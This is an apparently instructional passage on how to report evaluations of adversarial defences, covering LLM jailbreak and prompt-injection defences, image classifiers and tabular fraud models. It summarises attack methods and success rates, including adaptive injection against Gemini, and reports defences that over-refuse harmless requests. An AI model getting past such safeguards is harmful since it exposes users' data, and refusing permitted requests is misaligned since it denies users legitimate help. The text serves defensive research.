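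Most of this research concerns two kinds of attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as an input that a user writes to get around a model's safety mechanisms. In an indirect prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email.

A measured attack success rate is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy against a better attacker. The measured rate also depends on the judge, usually another language model, that decides whether each attack succeeded.

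"Undefended" is also a looser term here, because nearly every public model has had some safety training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a version of Claude without such training and about 14% of the time on one with it. Below, an undefended model is one without the added defence under test.

### Accuracy can hide refusals

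Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested their own defence and four earlier ones on five models. They reported an undefended row for every model, so readers can see how each measure of a defence's side effects changes. The table shows three pairs of rows. CAT is a form of adversarial training that alters the model's internal representation of words, and RT trains the model to recover from a harmful opening by refusing.

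| Model | Average attack success | General accuracy | Compliance, XSTest | Compliance, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, undefended | 14.2% | 58.5% | 72.0% | 99.3% |
| Llama2-7B with CAT | 8.8% | 59.2% | 20.0% | 95.9% |
| Llama3-8B, undefended | 10.9% | 61.2% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Llama3-8B with CAT | 3.0% | 62.1% | 18.0% | 85.0% |
| Gemma2-9B, undefended | 47.5% | 67.5% | 100.0% | 97.4% |
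| Gemma2-9B with RT | 39.6% | 51.4% | 100.0% | 97.4% |

After Llama2-7B is defended with CAT, it answers only 20% of the harmless XSTest requests, which resemble harmful ones, down from 72%. Its general accuracy rises slightly, so a paper that reported only that measure would make CAT seem like an improvement. General accuracy doesn't reflect the added refusals because it averages six standard tests of reading, common sense and science, which give a model little reason to refuse.

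Coalson and Hong used only 50 XSTest prompts, and the number answered fell from 36 to 10. That drop is far too large to be chance, but a difference of a few percentage points between two defences would be only one or two prompts.

RT on Gemma2-9B has the opposite problem, lowering general accuracy by 16 points without changing compliance rates. Measuring only over-refusal would not have revealed this drop.

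The average attack success rate can also mislead. CAT lowered the average on Llama2-7B from 14.2% to 8.8%, but it raised the success rate of one of the six attacks from 11.0% to 31.0%. An attacker who can choose the attack would care more about the 31.0% than the average.

Coalson and Hong's own defence had the lowest attack success of the five, at 1.6% averaged over all models. They write that it complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% for the earlier defences. In their table, the undefended models average 95.4%. The 88.5% is an equally weighted average of compliance on XSTest, which fell from 92.4% to 79.6%, and on Alpaca, which fell by only about one point. Their training data included 200 other XSTest prompts, which probably helped, so the loss on unfamiliar borderline requests could be larger.

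### Prompt-injection defences with utility measured

Papers on prompt injection often report utility, but Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that the usual ways of measuring it cannot reveal a loss. They also object that several papers tested mainly one injected instruction and that many left out adaptive attacks.

The main examples are StruQ and SecAlign, which fine-tune a model to ignore instructions inside the data it is processing. The original evaluations used a judge model to compare the defended and undefended models' answers separately with those of an older OpenAI model. The defended and undefended models won about equally often, so the researchers concluded that the defences preserved utility. But two models can beat a weak opponent equally often even if one is clearly worse.

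Jia and colleagues instead used the undefended model as the opponent. They also scored all three models on two benchmarks with known answers. OpenPromptInjection covers seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, and MMLU-PI is a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The table shows attack success on OpenPromptInjection under an attack that automatically searches for effective text.

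| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Wins against the undefended model | Utility, OpenPromptInjection | Utility, MMLU-PI | Success of existing attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | – | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | 21.60% | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 36.42% | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

Both defences lowered utility on both benchmarks. Random guessing on four-option questions would score about 0.25, so the drop on MMLU-PI from 0.45 to 0.35 halves the undefended model's margin over guessing.

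Which defence preserves more utility depends on the kind of measure. SecAlign wins more comparisons with the undefended model than StruQ does, but StruQ scores higher on OpenPromptInjection. An author could make either defence look better by reporting only one of these measures.

The original attack success rates for this kind of attack were 0.04 for StruQ and 0 for SecAlign. The higher figures in the table come from only 50 test cases, because the attack takes a lot of compute, so 0.46 has a standard error of about 0.07, much too small to explain the difference from zero. The defences did work against a simpler, fixed attack, cutting its success rate from 0.52 to 0.03 and 0.06.

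Jia and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI trained with a defence called Instruction Hierarchy, and concluded from scores of 0.71 and 0.73 that it "maintains utility". They had no version of GPT-4o-mini without the defence to compare it with, so they could not tell from these scores whether the defence had reduced the model's utility.

Detectors need different measures because they block suspicious inputs and leave the model unchanged. Some papers report only the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector gives a random attacked input a higher score than a random clean one. On OpenPromptInjection, the detector PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 but flagged 89% of clean inputs. Attention Tracker had an AUC of 1.00 on MMLU-PI but missed 69% of attacks.

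Both results are possible because AUC does not depend on the threshold at which a detector raises an alarm. In principle, an operator could keep the detector and change the threshold. Jia and colleagues reply that a high AUC does not guarantee that anyone can find a good threshold before deployment. Authors should therefore report false alarms and missed attacks at the threshold they recommend.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about robustness claims. A separate re-evaluation in 2025 found twelve published defences weaker than their papers had reported.

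### Eleven defences and three kinds of cost

Earlier comparisons of jailbreak defences mainly measured over-refusal. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this together with task performance and running cost, for eleven defences on six open models. (This is not the team behind TRADES.) The table gives some of their results for Mistral-7B. "Ordinary questions" are from the Open Assistant dataset, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

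| Mistral-7B | Unsafe requests accepted | Safe XSTest requests fully refused | Ordinary questions fully refused | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 28.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.55 |
| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 80.8% | 67.7% | 0.01 |
| Intention Analysis | 14.0% | 5.2% | 2.8% | 0.01 |
| Perplexity filter | 27.5% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 0.55 |
| LlamaGuard | 25.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 0.55 |
| SmoothLLM | 27.5% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 0.44 |

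Self-Defend, which asks the model to examine a request before answering, accepts almost no unsafe requests, largely because it refuses most requests of any kind. Intention Analysis refuses few ordinary questions but makes the model almost useless at mathematics. LlamaGuard, a separate model that checks the output, reduced accuracy from 0.24 to 0.09 on law questions and from 0.42 to 0.14 on health questions, though it appears to do almost no harm in this table. A developer who tested only mathematics would have missed the loss in the two subjects where a cautious checker is perhaps most likely to interfere.

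The perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues recommend this kind of rule-based defence as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, because it barely changes benchmark accuracy. With the filter, the six models fully refused between 42.9% and 44.9% of ordinary questions, compared with 1.6% to 2.8% without it. The filter lowered the acceptance of unsafe requests by at most 3.5 points. Few companies would want an assistant that rejects more than two in five ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues identify this problem in their section on over-refusal, but they give more weight to accuracy in their recommendation.

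The study's largest gap is in its safety testing. Its first column reports results on unsafe requests from XSTest with no jailbreak applied. The perplexity filter and SmoothLLM are meant to stop manipulated text, so these results provide little evidence of whether they work. A buyer can use the study to compare the defenses' drawbacks, but would need attack success rates from elsewhere to decide whether those drawbacks are acceptable.

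The text describes 250 unsafe and 200 safe XSTest prompts, but the percentages fit the reverse. An undefended refusal rate of 0.4%, for example, is one prompt in 250. Partial refusals also seem to be counted in two ways. For one defence on the Phi model, full and partial refusals of ordinary questions are 40.2% and 70.9%, which total more than 100%, so the partial figure must include the full one. For Self-Defend on Mistral, they are 67.7% and 0.8%, so the partial figure cannot include the full one. Full refusals are safer to compare because they don't have this inconsistency.

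Delay and energy use, which accuracy and refusal rates don't measure, varied most for defences that generate several answers to each request. SmoothLLM raised both to more than five times their original levels on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Benchmarks with a no-defence column

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common platform for testing prompt-injection defences and reports results for eight defences alongside results with no defence. The next table gives averages over 13 datasets covering question answering, summarisation, document search and code. The adaptive attack rewrites its injected text in response to what the defence does.

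| Defence | Utility without attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| PISanitizer | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| PromptArmor | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| PIGuard | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| PromptGuard | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| DataFilter | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| SecAlign++ | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| DataSentinel | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

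PISanitizer would look close to ideal in a paper that used only the fixed attack, because it stops almost all of those attempts without reducing average utility. However, the adaptive attack succeeds against it 86% of the time. Attention Tracker stops nearly every attack because it blocks most inputs, including most clean ones. Without the first row, a reader could not tell whether 0.58 reflected a serious loss or hard tasks.

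Averages over datasets hide large differences in how much a defence lowers utility. SecAlign++ lowered utility on code completion from 0.61 to 0.22 but left news summarisation almost unchanged, at 0.20 compared with 0.19. The utility scores also mix different measures, so the result on the dataset closest to a company's own use is more informative than the average.

The two detectors that Jia and colleagues tested rank in the opposite order in this study. Attention Tracker raised no false alarms in their tests but has the lowest utility of the eight here. PromptGuard flagged most of their clean inputs but loses only 0.08 in utility here. The datasets and settings differ, so one false-alarm rate cannot describe how a detector performs in general.

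Geng and colleagues probably understate the utility of SecAlign++ under the adaptive attack, which they report as only 45%. That average includes a score of exactly zero for each of the six datasets with long inputs. The undefended model and all the other defences that try to answer under attack have the same six zeros. On one of these datasets, SecAlign++ had 88% utility under the fixed attack, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 4% of the time, so the zeros look like missing measurements rather than true scores. Without them, average utility is 83%. The paper's text also gives DataFilter's attack success rates as 52% and 51%, which are its utility scores. The attack success rates in the table are 22% and 37%.

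Two older benchmarks, both from 2024, have clearer reporting conventions. AgentDojo tests models that use tools such as email to carry out tasks for users. It separately reports the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack, and the share of attacks that succeed, and it compares defences with an undefended agent. JailbreakBench matches 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar topics, which exposes a defence that refuses everything. It reports attack results for both undefended and defended models.

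AgentDojo scores task completion separately with and without attacks, which helps in interpreting a result that Geng and colleagues obtained with it. They list a utility of 0.52 and an attack success of 0.42 for GPT-4o without a defence, and 0.68 and 0.08 with DataFilter. A filter is unlikely to make a model better at ordinary tasks, so utility was probably measured under attack, where the filter lets the model finish tasks that injected text would have disrupted. Measuring how much utility the filter itself removes would require the scores without attack.

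SecAlign++ scored only 0.19 in the same test, but 0.52 may be the wrong score to compare it with. The defence works by fine-tuning a model, and GPT-4o's parameters are not public, so the SecAlign++ results probably come from a different model. The same doubt applies to its score of 0.58 in the main table.

Neither older benchmark shows whether a defence can withstand an attacker who has studied it. Shi and colleagues say that AgentDojo's evaluation, like some others, relies on non-adaptive attacks.

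### Google's report on Gemini

Outsiders can rarely remove the defences from a commercial model. Geng and colleagues, for example, found that a simple injected instruction succeeded 70% of the time against GPT-5, but only the developer can test the model without its defences to see how much they helped.

Google has published some results for Gemini with and without defences. Shi and colleagues first attacked a version of Gemini 2.0 that had no defences against prompt injection. They then used successful attacks as training data for Gemini 2.5 and ran new attacks against that model. In the tests, the attacker tried to make the model send out a user's private information.

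The choice of attack can greatly change how robust a model appears. A set of 1,799 prompts built to fool Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. When the attacker could adapt to Gemini 2.5, the best of three attacks succeeded in 53.6% of cases involving email and 94.6% of those involving a calendar. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

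The improvement is reported as an average reduction of about 47%. The average success rate fell from 89.4% to 42.1%, which is a drop of 47 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 53%. But the average includes an attack that stopped working altogether in the calendar test, while the success rate of the best attack in that test barely changed, from 100% to 94.6%.

They also tested a warning at the end of the prompt telling the model not to reveal private information. This gives a four-cell table of attack success for the strongest attack in the calendar test.

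| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 6.2% |

The warning was far more effective than the new training in this test. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning may be overfitted to such simple attacks and could stop users from sharing private data with people they trust. The figures also exclude the safeguards Google adds to the public product, so they do not measure the risk to its users.

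The evidence on the side effects of adversarial training is much weaker. Shi and colleagues argue that the training need not harm a model's general abilities, citing Gemini 2.5's score of 1392 on a public leaderboard where users vote for the better answer. That score matched other leading models, but it does not show what Gemini 2.5 would have scored without adversarial training. Gemini 2.0 cannot serve as the reference because the two models differ in many other ways, and general improvement between generations could easily hide a loss of a few points. Users' votes are also a poor test of whether the model now ignores legitimate instructions in an email or document.

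### Anthropic's classifiers, with the cost in full

Anthropic's work on constitutional classifiers comes closer to a complete report. The classifiers are separate models that check Claude's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

Sharma and colleagues report that, in their main automated test, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude with ordinary safety training and less than 5% of the time once the classifiers were added. They also report that the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and increased the compute needed to run the system by 23.7%.

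Counting all mistakes equally, as in the break-even calculations for image classifiers, makes little sense here, because help with a chemical weapon is far worse than a needless refusal. Let $p$ be the share of requests that are attacks, and let $w$ be how many times worse a successful attack is than a wrongly refused request. Ignoring the computing cost, the classifiers are worth having if

$$p\,w\,(0.86 - 0.05) > (1-p)\,0.0038.$$

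If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the defence passes only if $w$ is greater than about 47. Most people would put $w$ far higher for chemical weapons, so the defence passes.

The 0.38-point increase in refusals is an average over all conversations, most of which probably have nothing to do with chemistry. Sharma and colleagues say that the increase is more noticeable for chemistry questions. If 2% of conversations concerned chemistry and all the extra refusals fell on them, the classifiers would refuse an additional 19% of those conversations. A chemistry teacher would therefore need to know the increase for chemistry conversations, not just the overall average.

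The 86% is also not comparable with attack success rates from other tests, because Sharma and colleagues kept only prompts that had already worked on a model without safety training, which raises the undefended figure. The 14% mentioned earlier comes from a different set, a sample of prompts from human testers.

The paper's best-known result comes from an earlier prototype, not the enhanced system. People who knew the prototype's design and could earn up to $15,000 spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to jailbreak it. None found a jailbreak that got it to answer all ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The abstract distinguishes the "early" system from the "enhanced" one, though a hurried reader could easily credit one system with both the human testing and the small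 increase in refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that narrows this gap. The next table compares the three systems.

| | Prototype | Improved version | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | People trying to break it | Fixed set of new jailbreaks | Search for a universal jailbreak |
| Result | No jailbreak answered all ten questions at half detail | Success cut from 86% to under 5% | No jailbreak answered all eight questions at half detail |
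| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of traffic |
| Computing cost | Higher than the improved version | 23.7% more than without classifiers | 3.5%, relative to the previous generation |

The successor has a low refusal rate and was tested against universal jailbreaks. Its refusal rate and compute overhead are still hard to compare with the earlier figures, because the baselines have changed. The 0.05% is a total refusal rate, while the 0.38 points are an increase over the same model without classifiers. The 3.5% is relative to the previous system, while the 23.7% is relative to the unguarded model, so dividing one by the other would not show how much less compute the new classifiers use.

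## Writing or reviewing a complete report

Anthropic measured each generation of its classifiers against a different baseline, which makes the results hard to compare. Authors can avoid this by using the same rows and columns in every results table. For an image classifier, four rows and six columns are enough.

### The minimum results table

The table below applies this format to Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with figures from RobustBench and Bunzel. A question mark means neither source gives the figure.

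| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Budget | Extra data | Compute | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, same architecture, data and recipe | ? | ? | 8/255 | 20 million synthetic images | ? | ? |
| Strong public undefended model | 99.50% | ? | 8/255 | Unclear | ? | ? |
| Defended model | 92.44% | 67.31% | 8/255 | 20 million synthetic images | ? | ? |
| Best earlier defence, same architecture | 93.69% | 63.89% | 8/255 | 10 million synthetic images | ? | ? |

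The results for the first row, which would isolate the effect of the defence, are missing. The second row shows what a buyer could have without a defence. Authors should run the same attack on both undefended models as on the defended one, because robust accuracy near zero on the undefended models confirms that the attack works.

The last row is *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, from an earlier conference in 2023. Wang and colleagues' model is 3.42 points higher in robust accuracy but 1.25 points lower in accuracy on ordinary images, and it used twice as many synthetic images. Comparing only robust accuracy would hide the loss in ordinary accuracy and the extra data. If the previous record belongs to a larger network, authors should add a row for it.

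RobustBench has no columns for compute or seeds, so authors have to supply those figures themselves. Reporting compute matters because an older method might improve as much with the same extra training.

### When an undefended copy costs too much

By Zhang and colleagues' estimate, training an undefended copy usually adds less than a tenth to the computing time. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) write in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that robust training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. That seems high for standard adversarial training, but if it is right, the copy would add even less.

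Authors who still can't afford the full comparison have several options, listed from best to worst:

1. Train one undefended copy with a single seed, and say so. Chance variation between runs is small compared with a gap of several points.
2. Train a smaller network from the same family with and without the defence, and report its gap as an estimate for the larger one.
3. Quote published accuracies for the exact architecture, with their sources and recipes. A range is better than a single figure.
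4. Use a related architecture, label it as a proxy, and say whether it is larger or smaller. A smaller proxy will probably make the gap look too small.

If none of these is possible, the row should stay in the table with an empty cell, so readers can see what is missing.

### What NeurIPS already requires

NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, rejects papers without review if they omit its checklist. Several items cover columns of the table above. Authors must say whether they:

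- give all the training and test details needed to understand the results, including how they chose the settings;
- report error bars or similar information, and say what variation these capture;
- give the compute needed for each experiment.

The guidelines also ask whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs. An honest answer would give reviewers some idea of how many versions the authors tried. The older *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* asks for the exact number of training and evaluation runs.

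The NeurIPS checklist has no item on reporting results for an undefended model. NeurIPS asks authors for scripts that reproduce the new method and its baselines, but lets them choose the baselines. Authors can therefore complete the checklist truthfully without mentioning any performance lost to the defence. They can also answer "no" to a question if they justify it, and NeurIPS accepts, for example, that error bars would take too much computation. In its datasets track guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) invites reviewers to use the checklist as a tool, but a reviewer who wants the undefended model's results has to ask for them separately.

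Two other rules support the reviewer's case. The paper must stand on its own without the appendix, so if it claims that its defence preserves accuracy, the undefended accuracy belongs in the main text. NeurIPS also tells reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, which should reassure authors who fear that reporting a ten-point loss will get their paper rejected.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, so a measured accuracy $a$ on $n$ images has a standard error of

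$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

With 10,000 images, the standard error is about 0.26 points for the 92.44% figure and 0.47 points for the 67.31% figure. Doubling these gives approximate 95% margins of ±0.5 and ±0.9 points.

These margins are too wide for comparing two models on the same images, because an image that both models get right or both get wrong tells us nothing about which is better. Let $n_1$ be the number of images that only the undefended model gets right, and $n_2$ the number that only the defended model gets right. The accuracy gap is $(n_2 - n_1)/n$, and its standard error is

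$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{n_1 + n_2 - \frac{(n_1 - n_2)^2}{n}}.$$

RobustBench's undefended WideResNet-28-10 gets 522 of the 10,000 images wrong, and the defended one gets 756 wrong. Suppose that both models misclassify 350 of the same images. Then only the defended model is wrong on $n_1 = 406$ images, and only the undefended model is wrong on $n_2 = 172$. The defended model's accuracy is 2.34 points lower, with a standard error of 0.24 points. The standard error would be 0.35 points if the two models' mistakes were unrelated.

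The method matters more when two defences are close. The ninth and tenth models on RobustBench use the same architecture and number of synthetic images, and their robust accuracies are 67.73% and 67.31%, a difference of 42 images. This difference exceeds two standard errors only if the models disagree on fewer than about 440 images, and the leaderboard doesn't show that number. Authors could settle such questions by publishing $n_1$ and $n_2$, or the result for every image.

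Training adds a separate source of variation, which can be measured only by repeating the training. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.24 points. Neither calculation includes the error from using a weak attack.

### How common attacks must be

Let $G$ be the clean accuracy lost by choosing the defended model, $B$ the robust accuracy gained, and $p$ the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. If every mistake costs the same, the defended model does better when its gain on attacked inputs exceeds its loss on the rest:

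$$pB > (1-p)G, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \frac{G}{G+B}.$$

For Wang and colleagues' model, $B$ is 67.31 points if the undefended model scores zero under attack. That value and $G = 2.34$ give the 3.4% threshold calculated earlier.

Mistakes on attacked inputs may cost more or less than ordinary ones. If each costs $k$ times as much, the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{G}{G + kB}.$$

| Undefended reference | $G$ | $k = 0.1$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 10$ | $k = 100$ |
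|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench's WideResNet-28-10, 94.78% | 2.34 | 26% | 3.4% | 0.35% | 0.035% |
| Original WideResNet-28-10, 96.0% | 3.56 | 35% | 5.0% | 0.53% | 0.053% |
| Best undefended model, 99.50% | 7.06 | 51% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.10% |

With equal costs, the choice of reference alone nearly triples the threshold, from 3.4% to 9.5%. An author can therefore make the defence look more worthwhile by choosing the first row, or less worthwhile by choosing the last. A company should use the model it would otherwise deploy as the reference. Sampling error matters less. With the standard error of 0.24 points from the example above, the first row's threshold would lie between about 2.7% and 4.0%. Even if a better attack cut the defended model's robust accuracy to 60%, that threshold would rise only to 3.8%.

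The cost ratio can matter far more than the reference. A bank that loses a hundred times as much from a successful fraud as from an ordinary mistake might want the defence when one input in a thousand is an attack. If a successful attack does little more than spoil the attacker's own photo album, $k$ may be well below 1, and the defence would rarely be worth having.

The same formula can compare two defences. Compared with the earlier defence in the results table, Wang and colleagues' model has $G = 1.25$ and $B = 3.42$. If all mistakes count equally, it does better only when attackers alter more than 27% of inputs.

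### Two baselines for tabular data

Fraud detectors and credit-scoring models use tabular data, which mix numbers and categories such as salary, account age and type of device. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) compare defences on such data with two baselines. The "clean" baseline is an undefended model. For the "robust" baseline, they zero out every feature that the attacker can change, in both training and testing, so no attack within the threat model can affect the result.

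A useful defence has to be more robust than the first baseline and more accurate than the second. If it is less accurate than the second, the company could drop the vulnerable features and get a model that is more accurate and immune.

| Dataset | Task | Undefended model | Without changeable features | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | Detect automated accounts | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
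| IEEECIS | Detect fraudulent payments | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| HomeCredit | Predict loan defaults | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

On TwitterBot, dropping the features an attacker can change loses only 0.2 points, so Kireev and colleagues did not test any other defence there. On HomeCredit, an attacker can change 28 of the 33 features, and the model without them is only slightly better than guessing, so a defence has much more room to help.

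The second baseline revealed a failure on IEEECIS. When Kireev and colleagues trained a model to resist attackers with a large budget, its accuracy fell so far that dropping the three changeable features would have been better. If they had compared it only with the undefended model, it would have looked less accurate but more robust, and readers might have taken this for an ordinary trade-off.

The HomeCredit results show why counting a model's errors can mislead. Attackers made more profit against some models trained against attackers with a fixed budget than against the undefended model, because the training treated every loan as equally important. Where attacks differ in value, authors should report the attacker's profit as well as the success rate.

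The second baseline is not useful for images, because the attacker can change every pixel. A CIFAR-10 model given no pixels could only guess, with 10% accuracy.

### Do most companies need a robust model?

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should not build robust models yet. They use a simple version of the break-even calculation, in which every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and attacks never add to the robust model's usual mistakes. If the ordinary model has accuracy $A$ and the robust one loses $z$, then $G = z$ and $B = A - z$, and with equal costs the threshold is

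$$p > \frac{z}{A}.$$

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building. This threshold favours the defence, because real defended models lose a lot of accuracy under attack. With $B = 67.31$, the company could accept losing only 0.68 points of clean accuracy instead of 0.95. Bunzel finds no gap smaller than 2.18 points among the exact architecture matches on the main CIFAR-10 track.

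A defence must also save enough to cover its extra training cost. Suppose that a company makes a million predictions, 5% of inputs are attacks, $G$ is 2.34 and $B$ is 67.31. The defence then prevents about 11,400 mistakes. If it costs an extra $100,000 to train, it pays for itself only if each mistake costs the company about $9 or more.

Raff and colleagues also argue that attackers usually have easier options. Someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis could alter the medical record instead of the scan. They review eight publicised cases and find that measures outside machine learning would have reduced the risk in most. In one, criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass a face check and defraud a Chinese government tax office of $77 million. In-person registration with a cryptographic key would have been much harder to get around. A classifier trained to resist tiny pixel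 changes would probably not have helped.

Attacks are also less effective when the attacker knows less about the model. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. If attacks succeeded on a third of the images that RobustBench's undefended model classifies correctly, the model's accuracy would fall to about 63%. Even a defended model that lost no accuracy to these attacks would then gain at most 29 points, and the threshold would rise from 3.4% to at least 7.4%.

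One of their supporting claims is wrong. They write that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but for a given loss $z$, the threshold $z/A$ falls as $A$ rises, so the defence is easier to justify when the ordinary model is *more* accurate. The recommendation can still hold, because it depends mainly on attacks being rare.

The best place to challenge the argument is the share of attacks, $p$, which isn't fixed because attackers go where they can make money. Kireev and colleagues attacked an undefended neural network for fraud detection and could turn nearly every test example into a successful attack, with an average profit of $125. On loan applications, the average was between $400,000 and $600,000. These figures assume estimated costs and an attacker who can query the model freely, so they show that such attacks could be profitable but not how often criminals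 try them. Still, a company that measures $p$ before anyone has found a profitable attack could badly underestimate the share it will face afterwards.

Raff and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models are built into other firms' products, and they expect attacking models to become the easiest route for attackers as other security improves. Their risk ratings for other companies come from their own judgement, and publicised cases are a poor guide to attacks that nobody noticed or disclosed. The effort needed to attack a model has probably also fallen since 2023, now that language-model agents can break some published defences on their own.

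They suggest that companies estimate $p$ by carefully checking a random sample of predictions. If auditors check $n$ inputs and find no attacks, $p$ is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Around 90 clean checks would put $p$ below the 3.4% threshold, but a company with $k = 100$ would need more than 8,000. The auditors must also be able to tell attacks from ordinary mistakes. If they can only count mistakes, they can't detect a share of successful attacks smaller than the model's normal error rate of about 5%.

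A company can therefore reasonably do without a robust model if it has little to steal and good controls elsewhere, but the case for doing so is weak if it handles payments or loans.

### A reviewer's list

Each item below names a figure to look for and what nobody can conclude if it is missing.

- Clean accuracy of an undefended copy with the same architecture, data and recipe: how much accuracy the defence itself removed.
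- Clean accuracy of a strong public undefended model: how much accuracy a buyer would give up by choosing the defended model.
- The undefended copy's accuracy under the same attack: whether the attack works, and how much robustness the defence added.
- Robust accuracy under an attack designed for this defence, as the 2019 checklist recommends: whether the defence can withstand an attacker who knows about it.
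- Both accuracies of the best earlier defence, under the same attack and budget: whether the new defence is an improvement.
- Results without the extra data: whether the method or the data produced the gain.
- Number of seeds, the spread between them, and the images used to choose the checkpoint: whether a small gain is more than luck.
- Number of test images that only one of the two models gets right: whether a difference of a few tenths of a point is larger than sampling error.
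- Compute for each row: whether the older method would have done as well with the same training effort.
- For tabular data, accuracy without the features an attacker can change: whether the defence is better than dropping them.
- For a language model, refusals of harmless requests with and without the defence: whether attacks fail because the model refuses almost everything.
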